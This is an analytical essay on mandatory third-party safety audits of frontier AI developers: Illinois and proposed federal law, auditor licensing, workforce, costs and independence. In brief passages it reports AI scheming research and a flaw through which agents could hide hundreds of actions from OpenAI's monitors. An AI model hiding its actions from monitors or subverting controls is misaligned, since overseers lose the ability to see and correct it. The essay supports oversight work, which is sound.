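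The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on company premises.

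The report must contain seven things:

1. whether the company has substantially complied with section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation and the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement;
3. the detailed assessment of internal controls;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
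6. the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see that copy. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

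A company that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The emergency management agency can separately charge a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to file its registration statement or to correct false information in it. A company that just passes the $500 million revenue threshold would risk about 0.2% of a year's revenue by skipping its first audit. It might find the penalty cheaper than the audit, though its customers and investors would learn that it had skipped it.

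### Start dates and the federal route

The summaries also differ on when the duties begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both transparency reporting and audits. The statute sets that date for the framework and the audit, but not for transparency reports. LegiScan gives 1 January 2027 as the date the Act takes effect, so a company that relied on McDermott's summary could release a model in 2027 without a report it was legally required to publish.

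The framework and the audit become compulsory on the same day, so the first auditors could be checking a framework that is only weeks old, although most large developers will already have one because California requires it. The Act doesn't say what period the audit must cover or when it must be finished. The 30 days for publication start when the company receives the report, so the public may not see the first one until late 2028 or even 2029.

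A developer may be able to satisfy Illinois by following federal rules instead. The state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois. The designated rules must also be intended to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rules, and any breach of them counts as a breach of the Illinois Act. Oddly, the federal audit has to cover incident reporting, although the Illinois audit does not have to.

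### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress might one day qualify. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft also covered research funding, cybersecurity and teacher training, and could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its authors therefore split it up. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules for the most powerful models.

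According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would require "large" frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, which have higher revenue and spend more on AI development, would also face continuing assessments by independent verification organisations that the federal government licenses.

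The verifiers would have to judge whether a company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shortens the phrase to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", but the defined term in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the word "mitigation". An acceptable level of mitigation describes how good the safeguards must be, rather than how much danger may remain. Someone could approve a company's safeguards as the best available and still think the remaining danger too great. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, also says the verifier's job is to decide whether a framework is adequate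 for reducing catastrophic risk when the company follows it properly.

The penalties would be heavier than those in Illinois, at up to $1 million per violation per day.

OpenAI backs the requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced the position at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment of AI developers. Trahan's office told reporters that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The larger draft would override state laws on how developers build models, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Depending on the final wording, Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone has carried out an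 audit under it.

That is unlikely to happen soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December, but the hearing does not seem to have taken place by the start of December. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a Democrat, to chair the committee from January. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Voters seem to want action on AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say its form is still unclear.

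### Voluntary commitments in Washington and Europe

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of control in the accord. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, looking out for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls operate as intended. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should read both sets of findings and make sure that managers fix the problems.

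Banks and listed companies have similar arrangements. The external layer is closest to a compliance audit, since it checks whether controls operate as intended, and such controls can still guard against the wrong danger. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to directors who oversee management. But the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no test methods, doesn't require companies to publish the results, and has no legal force. Its text suggests that lawmakers might turn the steps into law over time, and it is a reasonable start on a list of what such a law should contain.

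The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. The evaluators supply evidence about a model but don't give an opinion on the company.

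### How California and New York lost their audit clauses

California nearly had compulsory audits before Illinois. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them. SB 53, which he signed the next year, does not require an audit. Latham & Watkins explain that developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the description is only a statement of their own policy.

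New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit clause. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the clause was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. In Illinois, most of the technology lobby opposed the audit too, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Virginia was more cautious and directed officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work.

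### Auditing without a recognised standard

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that the Illinois audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or authoritative safety standards to audit against.

This complaint combines two kinds of standard. The first covers how auditors plan, gather evidence, stay independent and report. Accountants have standards of this kind, and much of their content would carry over to AI. The second defines what counts as safe, and the trade groups are largely right about this kind. The Illinois Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which is the American name for the rules of financial auditing. An auditor can use those rules to decide how much evidence to collect about a pathogen test, but not to judge whether the test is any good.

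The NYU Stern Center replies that Illinois requires only a modest audit. The auditor checks the developer against its own published framework and doesn't have to decide what a safe model is. I think this is a good answer, but only if the framework is specific enough to check. The center quotes the kind of wording some developers use: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company would comply with that whether or not it consulted any experts.

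The Illinois penalties could make this worse, because when a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to "block at least 99% of dangerous requests" than a promise to "take appropriate measures." A legislature could require every important commitment to state a test, a threshold, what the company will do if a model crosses it, and who is responsible. Lawmakers can require a threshold without agreeing on what it should be. Auditors could also list the commitments they found too vague to check, which would at least embarrass the company.

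Another reply is that there is time to prepare, and that the law will create demand for methods and trained people. The Act became law almost 18 months before the audits start. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state agency use the time to issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Eighteen months is probably enough to write procedures for checking logs, approvals and public statements, but experts are unlikely to agree in that time on how safe is safe enough. Britain's experience after 1844 also suggests that competent auditors may not appear just because a law requires them.

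Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, says the government should set adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as the single public standard. The government would then license competing verifiers, who would improve their methods as the technology changes. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman wants the verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. This approach would avoid writing a test into law that is out of date a year later.

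Catastrophes are rare, so we can learn very little from outcomes about which verifiers are good. Suppose a careless verifier approves five developers, each of which has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The verifier would have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of going ten years without a catastrophe on its record. Near misses and smaller incidents would give more information, but somebody would still have to examine the verifiers' methods directly.

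For now I would base the audit on compliance with specific commitments and add judgements of adequacy where experts broadly agree, for example on how to protect model weights from theft. The FRONTIER Act instead requires judgements of adequacy for any company that is big enough. That puts the scrutiny where the danger is probably greatest, but it would also give the first verifiers the hardest work before they have had any practice.

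### Why auditing one model can mislead

Even with good criteria, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion by examining too small a part of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means judging the risk of a whole system or organisation from a partial or simplified unit, such as one component tested on its own. They say that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and a model is only one part of the digital systems.

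One mistake is to confuse the model with the product. Suppose an auditor puts 100 dangerous questions to a bare model and it answers 40 of them usefully, but the product's filter blocks 39 of those answers. An ordinary customer would therefore get useful answers to only 1 of the 100 questions, so testing the bare model makes the product look far more dangerous than it is.

The opposite mistake is to test only the product and assume the result holds for the company. Some employees may use the model without the filter, and for them the right figure is still 40. It is also 40 for a thief who copies the weights, since the filter is a separate program that the thief can leave behind. To judge the risk of theft, the auditor has to examine the security of the computers that store the weights and who has access to them, because testing the model won't reveal problems such as a former employee's password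 that still works.

Auditors who look only at released models make a related error. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A developer might use an unreleased model to write much of its own software, including the software that monitors other models.

A company's decision-making can fail even when its technical testing goes well. For example, a safety team might find a serious problem and recommend a delay, only for a manager to overrule it the day before the launch. The test report may be accurate and complete, but the control meant to ensure the company acts on it has failed. The auditor can discover this only by reading minutes and emails and interviewing the people involved. An audit of one model wouldn't show whether this was a single lapse or the way the company usually works.

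Brundage and colleagues would let auditors specialise, for example in information security or model testing, provided that together they cover the whole organisation. The Illinois audit covers a fairly broad range of activities, because section 10 deals with governance, internal use and the security of model weights as well as released models, but it covers a narrower range of harms. The Illinois framework has to address only catastrophic risk, whereas Brundage and colleagues would also include everyday failures, such as false medical information and buggy code, and social effects, such as addiction to AI.

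## Qualifying and staffing the auditors

An Illinois audit covers model testing, computer security and how managers make decisions, and hardly anyone knows all three well. The Act requires competence but creates no exam or licence, and no official approves the auditor in advance. Experience of contracting with frontier-safety experts counts towards competence, as Latham & Watkins note, so an accounting firm could apparently qualify without employing any machine learning researchers.

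### What the team has to know

One developer promised to test each new model on questions about pathogens and to block at least 95% of dangerous requests. Auditing even that single promise properly takes several kinds of expert.

Someone has to understand evaluation science, the design of tests and the interpretation of their results. Suppose the filter blocked 190 of 200 test requests, or 95%. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, so the company can't yet be sure it has kept its promise. An evaluation specialist would also ask whether these were 200 different requests or ten requests reworded twenty times each.

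A machine learning engineer has to confirm that the company tested the checkpoint it later released, and rerun some of the tests, which takes skill because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. A biologist has to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a pathogen or only sound plausible. An information security expert checks whether an intruder could switch off the filter or copy the weights. Someone with governance experience reads the minutes and interviews staff to find out who could have delayed the release. A trained auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough, keep records that another auditor could follow, and make sure the evidence supports the conclusion.

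A narrow compliance audit requires less specialist expertise than the judgements of adequacy in the FRONTIER Act. For example, a careful generalist can establish that the company ran its pathogen test, but judging whether the test was worth running requires a biologist.

### Who has these skills now

Accounting firms have by far the most trained auditors. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC employ about 1.5 million people worldwide, though only some of them do audits. Their auditors know how to sample records, check their own independence and ask senior managers awkward questions. The firms already audit the computer controls behind company accounts, but few of their staff have tested a frontier model.

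Specialist evaluators have the opposite profile. METR measures the length and complexity of the tasks AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Each had only a few dozen staff in 2025. Even a very small team of such specialists can find flaws that a generalist, who might check only that a safeguard exists, would miss. In July and August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

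But these specialists cover only part of an audit. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced further work by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, and Goodfire will try to understand models by studying their internal workings. The first assessments concentrate on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. They would not show whether a thief could copy the weights or whether the board listens to its safety staff. OpenAI chose that scope, but such research groups also have little practice in auditing boards.

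Security firms employ many thousands of people who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. They would probably find a former employee's password that still works, but most know less about how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Certification bodies such as BSI and UL Solutions also have thousands of staff, but most of them work on products other than AI. These bodies are good at checking many companies consistently against one written standard, so the lack of an agreed safety standard is a bigger problem for them than for a research group.

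Government institutes are among the most experienced testers of AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which a private firm would struggle to obtain. But it was not set up to sign audit opinions on companies, and doing ten audits a year would leave it less time for research. It could be more useful training and examining private auditors.

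### Licensing firms and people

A legislature could license individual auditors, audit firms or both. An individual licence gives the lead auditor a personal reason to do the audit well, since it can be revoked, and the auditor can take it to another employer. But no individual has all the necessary skills. A firm licence can require the right mix of staff, secure computers and a second partner to review each opinion. However, a small firm may stop meeting the staffing requirement if its only two biologists leave.

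Britain licenses both audit firms and individual auditors, and AI auditing probably should too. The firm would show that it can put together and supervise a competent team, and would have to report the loss of key staff. The lead auditor would hold a personal licence. Other team members would need only the qualification for their own part of the work.

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. Everyone who works on audits could take a short common course on evidence, independence and confidentiality, then earn an endorsement in model evaluation, security, biology or governance. A virologist who spends three weeks a year judging model answers should not have to learn how to plan an entire audit. Financial auditors similarly hire actuaries to check pension liabilities. The auditor must assess the actuary's competence and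 work, and remains responsible for the audit opinion.

That arrangement fails if the lead auditor can't tell good specialist work from bad. An accountant who has never run an evaluation might accept the margin of error in the filter test without asking whether the requests were independent. The lead auditor therefore needs enough technical training to challenge every specialist on the team, which would be the hardest part of the qualification to obtain.

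A written exam is a poor test of that ability. Examiners could instead give candidates a practice case with faults hidden in it. For example, the test logs might come from an earlier checkpoint than the one the imaginary company released, and the model might show a dangerous capability only when the tester gives it the right tools. To pass, candidates would have to find the faults and write a conclusion that the evidence supports.

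The specialist parts would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Someone who qualified by learning to question chatbots would not know how to test an agent that works for hours with access to other programs. Evaluators might need a new practical exam every two years, while ordinary refresher courses would be enough for the rules on evidence and independence, which change more slowly.

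Experience takes longer to acquire. Trainees at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales need at least 450 days of supervised work, normally over three to five years. A trainee who started on similar terms in January 2027 could not qualify before 2030, two years after the first Illinois audits begin. So the first licence holders will have to come from existing practitioners, much as Britain's 1947 Act admitted people with special experience as well as those with qualifications.

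Licensing everyone who already claims to be an AI auditor would let in unqualified people. These candidates could instead receive a three-year provisional licence if they submit two or three pieces of past work for anonymous review, and would then have to pass the practical exam to keep it. The founders of the profession should not control that exam alone, because they would gain from making it hard for competitors to enter. A government institute with no audit business could set the first exams.

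### What existing credentials certify

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced an AI audit credential in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The exam covers AI governance, operations and audit techniques. The credential is useful preparation for auditing a bank's lending software, and parts of it would suit the common course for frontier auditors, but it doesn't show that the holder can find out whether a model would help with a biological attack.

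Two international standards deal with organisations instead of individuals. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI, such as having policies, assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing risk, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. It covers part of what a licence for audit firms would cover, but for a much less technical audit.

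The British government wants to build a broader profession. Its September 2025 roadmap proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance requires, with certification of individuals to follow later. The government had earlier estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance and had about 12,600 employees. That estimate covers everything from software tools to checks for bias in recruitment, and very few of those employees work on catastrophic risk.

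Chartered accountancy bodies have mainly contributed guidance and training. In 2025, for example, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants and EY published a paper that distinguished checks of a company's AI governance from checks of how well a system performs. Under their existing standards, accountants can already give assurance on subjects other than accounts, provided they or their experts understand the subject.

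The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, is closer to frontier safety. It has published a standard for the independence, access and openness that outside evaluators should insist on. The standard would help a reader judge whether an evaluation was done under good conditions, but it doesn't test whether the evaluator is competent.

### California's register and its new verifiers

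California was the first state to create a public register of AI auditors. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open it. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An earlier version of the bill would have started two years sooner.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't require any company to have one. But if a frontier developer voluntarily hires a firm to check its compliance with California's frontier law, the firm would probably have to register. An auditor who checks compliance only with Illinois law would probably not, since the register form calls for a list of California laws.

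To register, an auditor files the following information and pays a fee:

- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words;
- its standard procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

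The agency will publish this information and give each auditor a number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

The Act does not require an exam, a minimum period of experience or any certification. It does require a firm to choose a team whose members "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills for the audit, including specialised expertise. This is sensible, because no one person can do everything an audit involves. But the agency doesn't have to check the team before the audit starts, so a new firm with two employees could appear in the same register as METR.

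The California Chamber of Commerce raised this concern when it opposed an earlier draft. Its witness, Laura Bennett, said a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The enacted version partly answers her by requiring the state to say prominently on a website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must also print their state registration number on their advertisements, and it is odd to rely on a website notice to keep people from reading too much into that number.

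The agency can adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, and could perhaps use this power to require training or an exam. But licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting all the Act's independence and competence requirements, including any standards the agency adds later. A new exam might therefore apply to a former METR researcher but not to an accountant who had never tested a model. Accountants' own rules do require them to be competent for each engagement, but a lawmaker who wants every auditor to pass the same technical exam should remove the exemption.

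A companion law requires more evidence of expertise. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether applicants employ or can call on people with "sufficient technical expertise", and it will have to decide what "sufficient" means. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

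The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the arrangement a voluntary framework. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, and an organisation can get the designation without auditing compliance with any state law. But if the agency sets demanding criteria, other states could use them; Illinois, for instance, could treat a Californian designation as good evidence of competence.

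| Scheme | What it certifies or requires | Does it cover frontier safety? |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA credential | An experienced auditor has passed an exam on AI | Very little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company has a system for managing AI | Only in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Competence and procedures of bodies that certify to 42001 | No |
| British plans | Individual professionals, at a later stage | Not specifically |
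| Accountancy licences | A person is qualified in accounting | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum standard | Conditions for an outside evaluation | Yes, but not the evaluator's skill |
| AB 1405 register | An auditor has filed information and paid a fee | No |
| SB 813 designation | An organisation has shown expertise in AI risk | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |

No scheme in the table yet tests whether a person or firm can audit a frontier developer. SB 813 could become the closest equivalent to a firm licence, but a legislature would still have to create the personal licence for lead auditors.

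### How many auditors the work would take

Apollo's new work at OpenAI gives a starting point for a staffing estimate. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside the company for four months, a total of two person-years. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess, which all concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on it. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

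If a full annual audit consisted of ten assignments of this size, roughly one for each subject that an Illinois framework has to address, it would take 20 person-years per company, or 200 for ten companies. This is only an illustration, because nobody has yet carried out such an audit and some subjects would take far less work than others.

Assignments can be much smaller. METR and Redwood's two researchers spent a total of six person-weeks on site, and ten assignments of that size would take a little over one person-year per company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. A team of three would put in 18 person-weeks over that period, so ten such assignments would take about 3.5 person-years.

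| Size of each assignment | Assignments per audit | Person-years per company | Person-years for ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people for three weeks (METR and Redwood) | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Three people for six weeks (illustrative) | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Six people for four months (Apollo) | 3 | 6 | 60 |
| Six people for four months (Apollo) | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Six people for four months (Apollo) | 20 | 40 | 400 |

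The number of auditors needed depends as much on the number of companies as on the depth of the audit. Only four developers almost certainly meet both American tests today, and Meta probably does too. With five companies, the central estimate falls from 200 person-years to 100. But the profession needs more people than these figures suggest, because auditors also spend time on training, improving their methods and reviewing each other's work. If they spend two-thirds of their time on audits, 200 person-years of work takes 300 people.

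The best-known specialist evaluators probably employ between 100 and 200 people altogether, and many of them do research that the field would not want to lose. The central estimate requires more people than that. Even ten audits with three Apollo-sized assignments each would need about 90 people. Not all of these have to be evaluation specialists, since accountants can review governance and security firms can test the protection of weights.

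Public bodies need people with similar skills. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024, and a government that also had to license and inspect auditors might need hundreds. Unless more people train for this work, a regulator could hire its best inspectors only by taking them from the firms it inspects.

### What the audits would cost

At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, including overheads, ten assignments the size of METR and Redwood's would cost roughly $350,000 per company. Three the size of Apollo's would cost roughly $1.8 million, and ten roughly $6 million. The first Illinois audits will probably be closer to the low end of this range because they mainly check compliance.

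These sums are modest for the biggest developers. Large technology companies typically pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, and a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on a $6 million safety audit. Even at twice the assumed cost per person, ten such audits would cost $120 million a year. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious limit than the price, at least until much smaller companies must also be audited.

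### Competing with the developers for staff

Auditors have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the companies they audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research posts with base salaries of several hundred thousand dollars, plus shares that may be worth much more. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised posts at up to about £145,000. Some people accept lower pay because they care about safety or want to publish their work, but a compulsory annual audit also involves routine checking, which researchers may find dull.

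Rules that protect independence make the shortage worse. Under AB 1405, a firm can't assign someone to an audit if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. This excludes some of the most useful auditors for a year, because former employees know best where problems might be hidden. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law bans job-seeking only while a person is working on the audit. The draft rule would have protected independence better, but it would also have deterred engineers who hoped to join a developer later.

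The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. A developer might therefore try to make its auditors agree not to work for any competitor for a long time. With only five to ten companies to audit, two or three such agreements could make an experienced auditor almost unemployable in the field.

Small specialist firms also risk auditing their own work. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client. If a developer relied on Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, Apollo would presumably have to leave that part of the audit to someone else. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which included stress-testing methods for preventing scheming, is less of a problem because testing a method is different from designing it. Such cases will keep arising in a field with only a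 few experts.

Consortia are the quickest remedy where no single organisation has enough expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest them alongside subcontracting. An accounting firm could manage the work and review governance, while METR tests the model and a security firm tries to steal the weights. But each member may do its own part well while nobody examines how the parts fit together. For example, the model testers may assume that employees can't switch off a filter, while the security firm never learns that the filter is important. The lead auditor has to look for such gaps and take responsibility for the whole opinion.

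Automation could reduce the work further. Software can compare the tested checkpoint with the released one every day, and an AI system can read far more logs than a person can. If log review takes 40% of the central estimate of 200 person-years, halving it through automation would save 40 person-years. People would still have to do the interviews and weigh the evidence. Auditors would also have to test the AI system by planting known faults in the logs and counting how many it finds. Using the client's own model to review the logs would be risky, because it might share the weaknesses the auditors are looking for.

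### Phasing in the requirement

A gradual start would give auditors time to learn. The following schedule is an illustration for a new law:

1. In the first year, audit the five largest developers against three subjects each, with provisional licences. At Apollo's staffing level this takes 30 person-years.
2. In the second year, cover all ten developers and five subjects each, which takes 100 person-years. Hold the first practical exams.
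3. From the fourth year, cover all ten subjects, which takes 200 person-years, and end the provisional licences.

Illinois can't follow this schedule exactly, because its audit duty covers every large frontier developer and all of section 10 from 2028. But it could encourage companies to finish their audits at different times of the year. If all ten companies wanted the full audit in the same three months, the 200 person-years of work would take 800 people.

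The schedule also has to leave room for trainees. If one person in four on a workforce of 200 is a trainee and training takes two years, only about 25 people can qualify each year. Secondments to government institutes and practice audits at smaller developers would add training places.

If too few people have qualified by the second or third year, it would be better to postpone auditing some subjects than to license people who failed the exam. A report that openly leaves out biological testing for a year is less dangerous than one in which an unqualified person approves that testing. AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe the limits of each audit, including anything within its scope that they did not assess.

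## Appointing and paying the auditor

Even a well-qualified auditor may go easy on a client that can replace it. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act's bans on financial interests and result-based fees stop the developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Federal licensing would not necessarily change this. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill under which developers would still hire the verifiers, which suggests that each would pick its own from the licensed list.

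### What one client is worth

Suppose a specialist audit firm has five clients, each paying $6 million a year, the central estimate for a full audit. Its revenue is $30 million and its costs, mostly salaries, are $27 million. If one client leaves, revenue falls by 20% to $24 million, and a $3 million profit becomes a $3 million loss unless the firm dismisses staff. The four remaining clients may also have heard why the fifth left. With perhaps ten developers to audit, the firm has only five other possible clients, all of which already have auditors. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients would lose 0.2% of its revenue and could look for a replacement among thousands of companies.

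Under accountants' international ethics code, a firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running must tell the client's board and have an outside accountant review the audit. After five such years, it must normally give up the client. A firm whose only income is equal fees from its clients needs at least seven clients to stay below 15%. In a market of ten developers, only one firm could have seven clients, so a legislature that copied the rule would push out specialist firms and leave the work to the big accounting firms.

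### Enron, the rating agencies and FTX

Being large does not make an audit firm independent of its clients, as Enron shows. Before the energy company collapsed in 2001, it was paying Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was therefore auditing arrangements it had helped design, and a harsh opinion could have lost it $52 million instead of $25 million. The firm could have survived that loss, which was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. But the partners who looked after Enron had much more to lose, and Andersen rewarded them for keeping clients happy. A large accounting firm that audits OpenAI would have the same weakness if the lead auditor's pay depended on keeping the account.

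Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank that met resistance at one agency could take the bundle to a more compliant competitor. This kind of shopping produces bad ratings even if every agency is honest. If each of three agencies has a 30% chance of wrongly giving a bad bundle the top grade, and their mistakes are independent, a bank that asks all three and uses the best grade has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7^3) of getting the top one. An AI developer could likewise ask three prospective auditors how they would interpret "substantially complied" before hiring one. Requiring developers to disclose every firm they approached would partly remedy this at little cost.

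At FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, the problem was apparently an auditor's lack of competence. The American securities regulator alleged that Prager Metis, one of FTX's auditors, had not properly considered whether it had the skills and resources for such a client, and had failed to understand the risk in FTX's close ties to a trading company with the same controlling owner. The firm settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Scholl gives the penalty as $745,000 and calls such fines insubstantial. A company that wants little scrutiny can hire an auditor who lacks the skills for the job, without having to corrupt a good one.

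Scholl adds that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to close one of only three or four firms able to audit a frontier developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

These cases show that paid auditors can fail, but not how much another system would help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence on that, from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and sent the results to the state regulator.

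The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. Roughly half carried on as before. For the others, the trial changed four things:

- it assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

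Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants with the new auditors also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), though the worst polluters accounted for much of that reduction.

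The trial tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show how well random assignment or central payment would work alone. The effect may also be smaller in AI. Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap routine service, and many seem to have made up their numbers. Today's frontier evaluators are mostly researchers who care about the answer and would be ruined by an invented result. They are more likely to soften a conclusion or avoid an awkward question than to invent one.

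Back-checks are harder in AI too. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but a safety manager may answer differently in a second interview. A back-check is easy, though, when the auditor has run tests on a saved checkpoint. If an auditor falsified 10% of 200 test results, someone who reran 20 of them at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false result. Back-checks are therefore worth copying regardless of who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite little other evidence on alternative payment models and decline to recommend one.

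### Separating the choice from the payment

The company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, and most of the alternatives make use of this.

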